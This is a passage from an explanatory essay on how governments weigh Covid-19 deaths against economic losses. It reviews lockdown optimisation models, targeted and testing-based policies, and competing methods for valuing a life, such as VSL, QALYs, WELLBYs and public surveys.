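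Caulkins and colleagues found ties even in a 2021 model in which the lockdown's intensity could vary over time instead of being only on or off, and which included public fatigue with restrictions. As the value placed on preventing a death rises, the best policy changes from one short lockdown to two, and then to a single sustained one. The first change is gradual because the second lockdown starts out very small, but the policy jumps to a sustained lockdown when the value reaches 49 times annual GDP per person.

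At that value, the double lockdown lowers the peak in infections by only about a quarter and leaves hospitals completely overwhelmed, while the sustained lockdown keeps unemployment at around 40% for more than a year. Without public fatigue, the value of a death at which the best policy jumps to the sustained lockdown falls by almost half.

For a less contagious disease, with an R0 of about 1.5, Caulkins and colleagues found three policies tied for best, each a single sustained lockdown. Unemployment peaks at about 10% under the mildest and closer to 20% under the other two. During most of the epidemic, policies that produce unemployment levels between those of the tied policies are worse. Caulkins and colleagues imagine seven identical countries ranked by unemployment on a day mid-epidemic. The second, fourth and sixth could all be following a best policy while the other four are not.

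They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that these policies are optimal, but they searched systematically and found nothing better. An undiscovered policy with a lower total could break a tie, but it wouldn't remove the jumps in general, because they come from how epidemics grow.

### Choosing between rules for hospital occupancy

Governments often tie restrictions to the number of patients in hospital. *When should lockdown be implemented?* (Doyle, Cumming and colleagues, 2024) compares four such rules for an invented disease with an R0 of 3 in a population of a million. Partial lockdown cuts transmission by 40% and full lockdown by 70%. The table shows the number of hospital patients at which each rule changes the restrictions.

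| Rule | Start partial lockdown | Start full lockdown | Ease to partial lockdown | End restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious easing | 100 | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| Suppression | 100 | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Slow control | 200 | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| Rapid control | 300 | 450 | 350 | 200 |

The study's total cost adds hospital admissions, weighted by w, to restrictions, weighted by 1 − w, after each is divided by roughly its highest value in any simulation. It also includes a heavy penalty for exceeding hospital capacity. The daily cost of restrictions is the square of the cut in transmission, so a day of full lockdown counts about three times as much as a day of partial lockdown. At w = 0.5, a day of full lockdown counts as much as 58 admissions.

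The best rule depends on w, but also on choices unrelated to the value of health. If the planner adds up losses over 360 days, the best rule is either slow control or suppression, depending on w. Over two or three years, each of the four rules is best in some cases. Reducing hospital capacity from 1,250 patients to 1,000 rules out cautious easing and slow control, because both have a first peak of 1,052 patients.

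Two planners with the same w can also choose different rules if one is more averse to risk. Doyle and colleagues simulated many possible arrival dates and coverage levels for a vaccine. With fairly optimistic expectations and a middling w, suppression had the lowest average loss. It did less well when they ranked the rules by a bad outcome, the loss that each rule exceeds only 5% of the time. If the vaccine is late, a government that follows the suppression rule bears the economic losses of a long period of restrictions and prevents few extra admissions.

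These jumps can occur without a hump in the total. With only four rules to choose from, any change of rule is a jump, even if the underlying trade-off is smooth. Doyle and colleagues note that a planner could search over all possible thresholds instead, though that would mean exploring a huge number of rules. Comparing more closely spaced rules would show which jumps come from the disease and which come from having so few rules to choose from.

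### What a planner can do near a switching point

A planner who suspects a jump can start by calculating the weight at which it occurs. She may be unable to say whether a death should count for €3 million or €6 million, but in the invented country with the hump she only needs to decide whether it should count for more than €4 million. If every value she finds reasonable is on the same side, the jump doesn't matter. If her reasonable values fall on both sides, she should tell whoever makes the decision that both policies are defensible, instead of presenting only the one that came out ahead.

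A compromise on strictness can be worse for both sides than giving in. Suppose one minister values a death at €3 million and another at €5 million, and they settle on r = 0.5. By the first minister's valuation, the total loss is €425 billion, compared with €400 billion under the strictest policy, which she opposes. By the second's, it is €575 billion, compared with €500 billion from doing nothing. Before they compromise, they should check that the total loss doesn't peak between the two extremes. If it follows the straight line that Müller and colleagues derived, a compromise would do little harm.

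When two policies are nearly tied, considerations the model leaves out, such as lost schooling or who bears the losses, can reasonably decide between them. One of the most important is whether the government can switch policies later. Plank and colleagues point out that a country can usually move from elimination or suppression to mitigation, but can rarely go the other way once the disease has spread.

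Suppose λ is €4 million and the planner thinks the disease is equally likely to kill 50,000 or 150,000 people if she does nothing. A year of the strictest restrictions would prevent all the deaths and cost €400 billion. Doing nothing also has an expected total of €400 billion, so the policies are tied. But if she imposes the restrictions for a month, at a cost of €33 billion, she may learn how deadly the disease is. If it would kill 50,000, she lifts them and the total is €233 billion. If it would kill 150,000, she keeps them for the year and the total is €400 billion. The average is about €317 billion, compared with €400 billion for committing to either policy at the start.

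The gain depends on learning something within the month and keeping the disease under control until then. Strict policies are also risky. If a more contagious variant appears or the public stops complying, the government may have to switch to mitigation while almost everyone is still susceptible, which would bring most of the losses of both strategies.

If a planner recalculates the best policy every week, small revisions to the estimates could push her back and forth across the switching point. Each reversal disrupts businesses and schools, and a long lockdown that ends halfway may achieve little. The rules that Doyle and colleagues tested guard against this. The government tightens restrictions at a higher number of patients than the one at which it relaxes them, and it must keep each level of restrictions for at least two weeks before tightening and three before relaxing. A planner could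 similarly switch strategies only when the other one is better by a clear margin.

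## When do the available policies matter more than the weight?

Two officials who both value a death at €4 million can still disagree about a lockdown if one thinks mass testing would work and the other doesn't. That weight determines which point to choose on the trade-off curve between health and economic losses, but the curve itself depends on the disease, the country and the policies the government can carry out.

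*Mortality Containment vs. Economics Opening* (Aspri, Beretta and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two rates. The first is the slope of the curve, which is the output a country has to give up to prevent one more death. The second is λ, the output the planner is willing to give up to prevent that death. A better test changes the first rate but not the second.

Suppose the government with the four invented policies could also run a testing programme that would result in 4,000 deaths and $15 billion of lost output. Partial closures, with 8,000 deaths and $20 billion of lost output, would no longer be on the curve. The testing programme would have the lowest total for any λ between about $630,000 and $30 million. Planners who valued a death at $1 million, $3 million and $10 million chose three different policies from the original four, but they would all choose the testing programme if it were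 available.

### What France could have done in 2020

*Analysis of the Tradeoff Between Health and Economic Impacts*, by Samson Lasaulce and colleagues, compares French policy from March to September 2020 with the best alternatives in a simple epidemic model. Each plan has four phases: a period before lockdown, the lockdown, a looser phase and a later adjustment. The planner chooses when the lockdown starts, how long the lockdown and the looser phase last, and the target reproduction number for each phase after the first. People gradually relax during each phase, so the reproduction number rises.

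The total cost is a weighted sum of lost output and the number of people infected. Lost output rises with the square of the cut in the reproduction number, so doubling the cut quadruples the loss. Lasaulce and colleagues scaled lost output so that France's 55-day lockdown came to €120 billion, in line with an economic institute's estimate from April 2020. They ruled out any plan in which more than 15,000 people would need intensive care at once, then searched a grid of all remaining combinations.

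In the model, France's actual policy leads to 6.88 million infections and €241 billion of lost output, while one alternative leads to 1.05 million infections and €231 billion. The alternative is better on both counts, so any positive weights favour it. The weights matter only for choosing among the efficient plans, which range from €206 billion with 7.16 million infections to €295 billion with about 23,000. Moving from the cheapest efficient plan to the €231 billion plan costs about €4,100 per infection prevented, or about €770,000 per death prevented at the 0.53% fatality rate that Lasaulce and colleagues cite for France.

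Most of the gap in infections seems to come from the start date. France locked down on 17 March, whereas the best plans start by 4 March. With the model's parameters, infections double about every 4.6 days before lockdown, so a 13-day delay makes the outbreak about seven times as large. Immunity does little to narrow this gap, because even under the actual policy, only a tenth of the population is infected by the end of September. The reported gap is similar, at a factor of 6.6.

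A French official could hardly have known this at the time. The model starts with 133,000 people already exposed on 1 March, a number that Lasaulce and colleagues worked out later from deaths. They also doubt that the public would have fully accepted a lockdown on 4 March, when the official figures may not have looked critical enough. When they gave the planner a wrong value for R0, the best start date and strictness hardly changed, but they still assumed the planner knew from the first day that a large epidemic was under way.

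The economic gain is less certain, because it is only 4% of the total and both totals are outputs of the model. Lasaulce and colleagues assume that the same cut in transmission costs half as much after lockdown as during it, partly because people have become more careful. If the cost stays the same throughout, the best lockdown lasts 53 to 83 days for a wide range of weights, and France's 55 days look reasonable.

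With the cheaper later phases, they recommend a lockdown of about a month that lowers the reproduction number to 0.4, instead of the 0.6 that France achieved. By their formula, that would cost about €75 billion instead of €120 billion. But France may not have been able to reach 0.4. They mention digital tracing and masks, as in South Korea, but a country needs to have those ready before the epidemic arrives.

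The comparison also stops on 30 September, so neither total includes the following winter, even though nearly everyone is still susceptible on that date under either policy. The model therefore gives good reason to think that an earlier lockdown would have prevented most of the infections up to then, but not that it would have saved money.

### Treating age groups differently

When a disease is much more dangerous for some people than for others, a government can also improve the curve by restricting each group differently. In *Optimal Targeted Lockdowns in a Multigroup SIR Model*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2021) divided American adults into three groups, aged 20–49 (with a fatality rate of 0.1%), 50–64 (1%) and 65 or over (6%). In their model, a full lockdown reduces a group's contacts by 75%, people at home produce 40% of their usual output, and a vaccine arrives after a year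 and a half.

| | Same rules for everyone | Separate rules for people over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Output lost if 0.1% of adults die | 25.9% of a year's GDP | 17.6% of a year's GDP |
| Share of adults who die if the loss is 10% of a year's GDP | 0.72% | 0.27% |

Adding a third set of rules for the middle-aged brings almost no further gain, because the main reason to restrict anyone under 65 is to protect older people. If the government limits the loss to 10% of GDP, separate rules lower mortality in all three groups, from 2.75% to 0.73% among the oldest. If it instead aims for 0.1% mortality, the middle-aged are freer to go out than under uniform rules, and their mortality rises from 0.06% to 0.14%.

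A better trade-off between deaths and output doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. Suppose a planner's weight makes 0.1% mortality the best choice under uniform rules. If she keeps that weight when separate rules become available, the best policy has 0.26% mortality and costs 10.5% of GDP. (The 10.5% figure appears with the simulation, but the article's text gives 12.8%.) She could have kept mortality at 0.1% and reduced the economic loss from 25.9% to 17.6%, but at her weight it is better to accept more deaths and save more output.

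Her choice depends on how much output is lost per death prevented. Under uniform rules, lowering mortality from 0.72% to 0.1% costs about 26 years of average output per death prevented. Under separate rules, lowering it from 0.26% to 0.1% costs about 45 years. Her weight is about 41 years per death, so she accepts the first reduction but not the second.

The losses in this model depend heavily on how contagious the disease is. Marginal Revolution's *A multi-risk SIR model with optimally targeted lockdown* (2020) quotes the abstract of the original working paper, in which targeting cut mortality from 1.83% to 0.71% at a loss of 24.3% of GDP. The working paper used an R0 of 2.4, which the published version lowers to 1.9 because basic precautions such as masks had reduced transmission. Targeting brings a large gain in both versions.

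Which group to restrict is less clear. Cortes Balcells, Krueger and Bierlaire (2024), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Activity-Travel Policies for Epidemic Control*, simulated daily travel in the Swiss canton of Vaud under policies that could close workplaces, shops, schools and leisure activities to some age groups but not others. At a GDP loss of 5%, group-specific rules reduced deaths from 105 to 65. In this simulation, the best policy put stricter limits on people aged 18 to 64 and left children and the elderly free to do most things.

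Part of the reason may be how the model calculates economic losses. Its formula bases the loss on the size of the restricted group, not on what the group produces, so keeping a retired person away from work counts as the same loss as keeping a 40-year-old away. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people over 65 produce about a quarter as much as younger adults, so restricting them reduces output much less. Several of the Vaud policies also close workplaces to everyone aged 18 to 64 for 50 to 116 days at a loss of just 3.3% of GDP, which is hard to believe even if many of them can work from home.

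*Optimal Lockdown Policies driven by Socioeconomic Costs* (2021) concludes that the gain from targeted restrictions comes from setting different lockdowns for different age groups, rather than from isolating the elderly from everyone else. In these models, uniform rules do worse than targeted ones, but a government that restricted the wrong group could lose much of the benefit. None of the models settles whether it is fair to restrict people by age.

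In the Vaud model, speed matters at least as much as targeting. For the same GDP loss of 3.3%, deaths rise from 21 to 128 when the government takes 40 days to react instead of 10.

### Testing and isolation

A lockdown keeps everyone at home because the government doesn't know who is infected. If it can find those people and isolate them, the others can keep working. *Balancing economic and epidemiological interventions in the early stages of pathogen emergence* (Dobson, Ricci and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in a model of the first three years of an epidemic. Eliminating the disease by lockdown alone required cutting economic activity by 33 to 36% for up to ten months. Testing and isolating the contacts of infected people reduced output by 3% for about a year if it started within two weeks. Starting up to a month late raised the loss to about 5%, for up to two years.

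Those figures assume that the government finds every contact. If tracing is poor enough, testing people at random works better. But when few people are infected, most of the positive results from random testing are wrong. The tests in the model wrongly identify 10% of healthy people as infected, so testing 1,000 people, one of whom has the disease, would produce about 100 false alarms.

Testing capacity also affects how long a lockdown should last. Dobson and colleagues simulated a country that can lock down after 4 weeks but can only test at full scale after 16. With high testing capacity, the best policy ends the lockdown as soon as testing begins. With a third of that capacity, the lockdown usually lasts more than two months longer. So a poorer country that can test less may need a longer lockdown than a rich one with the same λ.

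Chakrabarti, Krasikov and Lamba (2022), in *Behavioral epidemiology*, fitted a model to American data on tests and deaths. At a standard value of life, the best policy in the model closed about 40% of the economy for 14 months, and about 350,000 people died. With no lockdown, about 750,000 died, but more effective testing from the start reduced deaths to below 400,000. Better testing alone therefore prevented nearly as many deaths as the lockdown.

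These two models treat people's own behaviour differently. Chakrabarti and colleagues assume that people avoid company when infection is likely, and the trade-off curve becomes much worse when they remove this response. Dobson and colleagues don't include such a response. For Sweden, their model without any intervention would predict around 400,000 deaths, while the country had about 20,000. Sweden had some restrictions, but the error is so large that people probably also did a lot to protect themselves. The model must therefore overestimate how much lockdowns and testing achieve compared with doing nothing, though its comparison between the two may be more reliable.

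### Can both losses fall at once?

If frightened people stay at home and sick people can't work, an uncontrolled epidemic also reduces output. Earlier examples had no economic loss at r = 0. To include this effect, suppose the economic loss, in billions of euros, is

E(r) = 400r² + 80(1−r)²

The first term is the cost of the restrictions, and the second is the output lost to illness and voluntary caution. Deaths, in thousands, are 60(1−r) + 40(1−r)², as in the U-shaped example.

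| r | Deaths | Lost to restrictions | Lost to illness and caution | Total economic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | €0bn | €80bn | €80bn |
| 1/6 | 77,800 | €11bn | €56bn | €67bn |
| 1/3 | 57,800 | €44bn | €36bn | €80bn |
| 1/2 | 40,000 | €100bn | €20bn | €120bn |
| 1 | 0 | €400bn | €0bn | €400bn |

The slope of E(r) is 960r − 160, which is negative until r = 1/6. Up to that level, stricter restrictions reduce both losses, so milder restrictions are worse whatever the weight. Even a planner who gave deaths no weight would choose r = 1/6. Above that level, stricter restrictions still reduce deaths but increase economic losses, so the best level depends on λ. At €4 million per death, for example, it is about 0.56.

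People who say there is no trade-off between lives and livelihoods may be comparing restrictions with doing nothing. In this example, r = 1/3 has the same economic loss as r = 0 and 42,000 fewer deaths. But it costs €13 billion more than r = 1/6, so a planner who considers all three still faces a trade-off.

The result also depends on the first restrictions being very cheap. If they cost 400r instead of 400r², the slope of total economic loss at r = 0 is 400 − 160 = 240, so the loss rises from the start, even though the epidemic does just as much economic damage as before. A planner therefore needs to know whether a slightly stricter policy would prevent more economic harm than it causes, not only that the epidemic harms the economy.

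### How much did people stay at home by choice?

Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone location data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by about 60%. Governments issued stay-at-home orders when the disease was spreading and people were becoming afraid, so a simple comparison of places and weeks with and without orders can't separate the effect of the orders from the effect of fear. That comparison would suggest that the orders alone cut visits by about half.

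To separate the effect of the orders from that of fear of infection, one study compared businesses in the same local economy but under different rules. In the Quad Cities, for example, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois were under an order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, never were. Visits collapsed on both sides of such borders, and the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same industry, as one would expect if they feared infection. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by about 5%.

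Goolsbee and Syverson cite a larger estimate from Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies but couldn't rule out that the fall had begun before the policies did. Border comparisons can also miss part of an order's effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may take a lockdown as a sign that the outbreak is severe. If an order in Illinois also frightened people in Iowa, visits would fall on both sides, and the comparison would count that fall as voluntary. Visits are also only a rough measure of output, since people may shop less often but spend more each time.

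If the low estimate is right, lockdown orders caused much less of the 2020 recession than many people assumed, and lifting them early would have restored little output. But this doesn't necessarily make an order better value, because an order that changes behaviour only slightly probably prevents fewer infections too. If an order costs a tenth as much as expected and prevents a tenth as many deaths, its cost per death prevented is the same as expected.

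There is still a case for orders, because people who decide for themselves whether to go out don't bear all the harm of infecting others. Chakrabarti and colleagues estimated from the American data that people avoided infection as if catching the disease would cost them about a year and a half of wages, and infecting others would cost them only another 50 days' wages.

### Did elimination countries lose less output?

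Some researchers argue that governments didn't have to choose between health and the economy, because countries that tried to eliminate Covid-19 did better on both. The University of Oxford's *Policies for COVID-19 elimination, not mitigation, have been best for health, economy* (2021) reports a comparison in *The Lancet* covering the first 12 months of the pandemic. On average, countries that aimed for elimination had fewer deaths, better economic growth and milder restrictions than those that aimed for mitigation. In similar figures from SUERF, a European network of economists and central bankers, GDP fell in the second quarter of 2020 by 4.5% in countries with a "Zero Covid" strategy and by 11.7% in countries where the virus had overwhelmed the health system. Part of that gap reflects how badly the second group's outbreaks went rather than which strategy those countries chose.

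Researchers also disagree about which countries belong in the elimination group. The *Lancet* comparison counted Australia, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, exclude Iceland, Japan and South Korea, arguing that they controlled the disease without aiming to eliminate it. Their list is Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan.

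They compared these five with 188 other countries in 2020 and 2021. After adjusting for age, they found that the elimination countries had about 2 fewer deaths per 100,000 people than normal, and the others had about 167 more. They also looked for a link between border restrictions and GDP growth across all the countries, rather than comparing the two groups, and found no consistent one. This result supports neither the claim that elimination was better for growth nor the view that closing borders ruined economies.

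Differences between countries could explain some of the pattern. Four of the five are islands, and islands had far lower excess mortality overall. Longer border closures were associated with lower mortality only on islands, and the association weakened when Boyd and colleagues adjusted for government corruption. The economic figures are also subject to revision. The New Zealand public health group PHCC criticised a report for using a 4.8% fall in the country's 2020 GDP when the updated official figure was 2.9%. It added that such comparisons need to allow for country size and dependence on trade and tourism.

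Even if the correlation were perfect, an individual government could still have faced a trade-off, since countries such as Taiwan and Spain may have had different curves. To find out what elimination would have cost in a given place, researchers have to compare strategies for that place, as in the New Zealand model described earlier.

*Association of Simulated COVID-19 Policy Responses for Social Restrictions and Lockdowns* used a similar model for the Australian state of Victoria to compare two versions of elimination with tighter and looser suppression. When only health and health-care costs were counted, one of the elimination policies was the most cost-effective in 99% of simulations if the planner would pay more than $15,000 for a healthy year of life. When GDP losses were included, one of them was best in about three quarters of simulations. A planner in Victoria could therefore be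 fairly confident in elimination without knowing exactly what a healthy year was worth.

That result may not apply elsewhere. *Is SARS-CoV-2 elimination or mitigation best?* (Martignoni, Arino and Hurford, 2024) concludes that elimination may suit regions with few travellers, few points of entry and limited health care, while mitigation may be more feasible in large, well-connected cities. The best strategy can also change over time. Vietnam gave up its zero-Covid policy in 2021, after a record fall in GDP and warnings from businesses that lockdowns were crippling them.

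## Where do the numbers for the weights come from?

A government that knows what its policies can achieve still needs a value for λ. Officials usually take it from research on what people pay for safety, or from what a health service pays for treatment. Researchers have also asked the public to choose between pandemic policies, and have tried to infer λ from what governments did in 2020. The resulting values differ by a factor of more than 100.

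### What people pay to avoid small risks

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of dying, divided by the size of that cut. In an example from the EPA, 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, which gives a VSL of $10 million.

Researchers can ask people such questions in surveys or look at wages, since dangerous jobs often pay more, as the Cato Institute, an American think tank, points out. If 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year in a job that kills one more of them a year than a safer job would, together they accept $10 million for one expected death. But workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, and those who mind danger least may take the riskiest ones. In surveys, people have to put a price on probabilities they rarely think about.

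The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a VSL of $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. According to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), the central figure is based on a review of earlier studies, which gave a range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million at 2013 prices and incomes. The department took the midpoint, $9 million, and has since raised it by about 55% for inflation and higher earnings. It assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, which becomes a problem of fairness when people's incomes differ.

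A rate estimated from tiny risks may not fit large ones. At $14.1 million per statistical life, a person would pay $141 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. The same rate implies paying $1.41 million to avoid a 1 in 10 risk, which few people could do. As the payment takes up more of someone's money, each further dollar becomes harder to give up, so they would pay less per unit of risk. If people instead have to be paid to accept a risk, the rate understates how much they would require for a large one, and many would refuse a 1 in 2 chance of death for any sum.

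Severe epidemics involve risks of this size. In the American model of targeted lockdowns described earlier, infection kills 6% of people over 65, so the HHS rate would value preventing an otherwise certain infection in one of them at $846,000. *Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* (Balmford, Annan and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a person would give up between a quarter and a half of one year's consumption to avoid the mortality from Covid-19, which is a much larger sacrifice than paying $100 for slightly more safety.

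### From a death to a year of life

The VSL is the same for a victim who would have lived another 40 years and one who would have lived another two. To value years of life instead, HHS divides the VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, the average age in the studies it uses. That life expectancy is 40.7 years, or 23.1 years after discounting at 3% a year. Dividing the VSL of $14.1 million by 23.1 gives about $611,000 per year of life.

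Oddly, under this method, an official who discounts the future more heavily counts an older person's death as a larger loss. At a discount rate of 7%, the 40-year-old has only 13.7 discounted years left, so each is worth $1.03 million. If an older person loses ten years, those years count as 8.5 at a 3% rate and are worth $5.2 million. At 7%, they count as 7.0 and are worth $7.2 million.

The main weakness is the assumption that people value safety in proportion to the years they have left, which may be false. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*, the 2003 federal guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age but recommends that they consider reporting both VSL and life-year figures.

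HHS calculates the value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in the same way. Because people are not in perfect health for the rest of their lives, the 40-year-old's 23.1 discounted years contain only 19.5 QALYs. A QALY is therefore worth more than an ordinary life year, at $726,000.

### What a health service pays for a healthy year

British figures are much lower. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, valued a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to *Cost Benefit Analysis*, a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Livermore, 2025). The Treasury rewrote the guide in February 2026. NICE, which decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for, raised its threshold in 2026 from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000.

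The UK government doesn't use a single value. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes that the health department uses the £70,000 figure when it appraises its own options, but NICE uses a lower one for medicines. For treatments of ultra-rare diseases, NICE can use up to £300,000.

A threshold of this kind is supposed to reflect what else the health service could do with the money. If the NHS can gain one QALY for £30,000 elsewhere, then paying £60,000 for a QALY from a new drug means losing two QALYs to gain one. NICE's thresholds reflect this imperfectly. The old range was not based on evidence about what NHS money buys. The new one followed a government decision, and NICE gives supporting the life sciences sector as one of its aims.

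QALYs also depend on how people rate different states of health. A common method is the time trade-off, in which people say how many months of normal life would be as good as 12 months in a worse state. *Subjective burden of government-imposed Covid-19 restrictions in Switzerland* describes a 2022 survey that applied this method to lockdown, offering respondents a choice between 12 months of strict lockdown and a shorter period of normal life. Someone who finds ten months of normal life just as good as 12 months of lockdown is losing a sixth of a year's quality of life to the restrictions.

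### Points of life satisfaction

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. If a healthy person's satisfaction is 8 and a life at 1 is no better than death, a healthy year is worth 7 WELLBYs, or £91,000.

The advantage of WELLBYs is that they measure loneliness and boredom on the same scale as death. If a three-month lockdown lowers the life satisfaction of 60 million people by half a point, the loss is 7.5 million WELLBYs. About 107,000 deaths would cause the same loss if each person who died lost ten healthy years.

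The result depends heavily on where death belongs on the scale, which is hard to establish from surveys of living people. If a life rated 3 is no better than death, a healthy year is worth only 5 points, and the same lockdown counts as much as 150,000 deaths. The method also assumes that a point means the same to everyone and at every level of the scale.

In *Assessing the wellbeing impacts of the Covid-19 pandemic and three policy types*, Adler, Bradley and colleagues compare the VSL, life-year and QALY methods with a social welfare function, which estimates each person's wellbeing before combining the results. They prefer the social welfare function, which does not need a single λ for everyone.

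### The same 1,000 deaths at seven rates

Suppose restrictions would prevent 1,000 deaths, and each victim would otherwise lose ten years of healthy life. The table shows the largest economic loss that each method would justify. The British VSL, as reported by the Cato Institute, is the economist Kip Viscusi's estimate for risks like those of Covid-19, adjusted for British incomes.

| Method | Value | Largest acceptable loss |
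|---|---|---|
| US VSL (HHS) | $14.1m per death | $14.1bn |
| US QALY (HHS) | $726,000 | $7.3bn |
| US life year (HHS) | $611,000 | $6.1bn |
| British VSL (Viscusi) | £5.6m per death | £5.6bn |
| UK WELLBY (Treasury) | £91,000 per healthy year | £0.91bn |
| UK QALY (Green Book) | £70,000 | £0.7bn |
| UK QALY (NICE) | £25,000–£35,000 | £0.25–0.35bn |

The table counts all ten years in full. Discounting them at 3% would lower the figures based on years by about 15%.

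The largest British figure is 16 to 22 times the smallest. If the restrictions cost £2 billion, the VSL is the only one of the four British figures that would justify them.

Part of the gap arises because a typical person in VSL studies stands to lose about 40 years of life, rather than ten. Dividing Viscusi's £5.6 million by the 23.1 discounted years that HHS uses gives about £242,000 per year, or £2.4 billion for the 1,000 deaths at ten years each. That is still seven to ten times the value at NICE's threshold.

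Most of the remaining gap arises because a VSL measures how much other spending people would give up for safety, while NICE's threshold is meant to measure how much health a fixed budget can buy. If people would pay £242,000 for a healthy year and the NHS can produce one for £30,000, both numbers can be right, and the NHS budget is probably too small.

For restrictions, what people would pay is usually the better guide, because most of the lost output is money they would have spent on other things. But the threshold matters if a recession leads the government to cut health spending. At £30,000 per QALY, a £300 million cut to the NHS would lose 10,000 QALYs, as many as the restrictions save by preventing the 1,000 deaths. A planner should count that loss in H.

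The choice of method can decide whether a lockdown looks worthwhile. VoxEU's *Valuating health vs wealth* notes that as many as 20% of people over 70 who died of Covid-19 would probably have died within a year anyway. It finds that lockdown is much less likely to have a net benefit if a QALY is valued at £20,000 to £30,000. But it argues that what counts is how people value these particular deaths now, not old wage data or a drug threshold, partly because those people will vote on the politicians who decide.

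### Asking the public to choose

*Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) reports a survey about how to end the lockdown, which 1,009 Dutch adults completed. The survey was done on 22 April 2020, the day after the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, spoke of "diabolical dilemmas" at a press conference that almost half the country watched.

Chorus and colleagues asked each respondent to make nine choices between two strategies, described only by their effects, such as deaths, lasting injuries, children falling behind at school, households losing income, and a one-off tax in 2023. Deaths ranged from 8,000 to 18,500 and the tax from €1,000 to €5,500 per household. The researchers then calculated the weights that best predicted people's choices. This method avoids asking people directly what a life is worth, a question they find very hard to answer.

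On average, 10,000 extra deaths put people off a strategy as much as an extra €2,912 in tax per household. Across about eight million households, that tax comes to €23.3 billion, or €2.3 million per death. The Dutch road authority uses a similar figure, €2.6 million.

Respondents would also accept 18 more children with a lasting disadvantage at school to prevent one death, or 77 more households losing over 15% of their income for over three years. If each household has an income of €40,000 a year, they would lose at least €1.4 million in total. The actual losses would be higher, so this answer is roughly consistent with the one about tax.

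Respondents varied widely around the average. Chorus and colleagues sorted them into three groups by preference, and the estimates imply a different λ for each group.

| Share of respondents | What they cared about | Implied value per death |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Mainly tax, with no clear weight on deaths | €0.2m |
| 29% | All the effects, especially injuries, schooling and income | €3.5m |
| 51% | Mainly deaths and pressure on health workers | €7.7m |

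The average of these three values, weighted by group size, is about €5 million, more than twice the figure from treating everyone alike. The value for the largest group is imprecise because tax had so little effect on its choices. Older people were over-represented in the first group, although they were most at risk. The survey doesn't yield a single λ without a rule for combining people's preferences.

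Some people may also object to any trade of more deaths for lower taxes. Chorus and colleagues tested whether respondents disliked strategies with this trade more than their separate weights on deaths and taxes would predict. In one version of the analysis, three quarters did, and the remaining quarter were drawn to such strategies. In simpler versions, only about 10% showed the aversion. The experiment wasn't designed to separate this effect from the ordinary weights, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

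Highly educated people were over-represented too. The survey also left out victims' ages, because officials said age was not relevant to the trade-offs they faced. It therefore can't show whether the public would give more weight to the deaths of people who had more years left to live.

Other surveys asked about infections rather than deaths, so their answers are harder to convert into λ. For *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases, Social-Distancing Restrictions, and Economic Impact*, Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson surveyed about 6,000 American adults in May 2020. The largest group, 36%, was reluctant to accept any increase in infections. Another 26% wanted to keep nonessential businesses closed for longer, whatever the infection risk. But 25% would let up to 16% of the population catch the disease if the economy recovered in two years instead of three, and the rest would accept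 more than 20% catching it to reopen in May rather than later. To turn such answers into dollars per death, a planner would need a fatality rate and a dollar value for recovering a year sooner.

Some surveys report how much each effect influenced people's choices. *Pandemic Fatigue and Preferences for COVID-19 Public Health and Social Measures* describes a Chinese experiment in which the risk of infection accounted for 46% of the total influence and lost income for 31%. These percentages aren't values of w, because they depend on the ranges of risk and income loss that the researchers offered.

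Preferences may also change once an emergency is over. Murray-Watson, Ekanayake-Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptability of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions to Prevent the Risk of COVID-19 Infection*, ran two American surveys of about 2,500 people each between May and December 2024. On average, respondents would accept closing nonessential businesses only if it prevented more than 75 infections per 100 people within a month. The highest infection rate in the survey was 20 per 100, so in effect they rejected closures. Democrats would accept closing businesses no matter how few infections this prevented, while Republicans and independents would not accept it at all.

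People in one survey were told that a vaccine was available and that 1 in 100 infected people would need hospital care, while people in the other were told that there was no vaccine and that 5 in 100 would. Preferences were about equally strong in both surveys. If people had weighed the harm carefully, they should have given considerably more weight to an infection five times as likely to put someone in hospital. Neither survey included deaths or lost income, so neither gives a value for λ.

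People may not regard all deaths as equally bad. Yang (2024) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine being policymakers who could prevent only one of two harms. They were keener to prevent deaths caused by an economic downturn than deaths from Covid-19. A planner who used these preferences would need separate weights for different causes of death.

### Inferring a price from the date of lockdown

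Researchers can look at what a government did and work out which λ would justify it, instead of asking people. Balmford and colleagues tried this for nine countries in spring 2020, using the date each country locked down (for China, the date for Hubei province).

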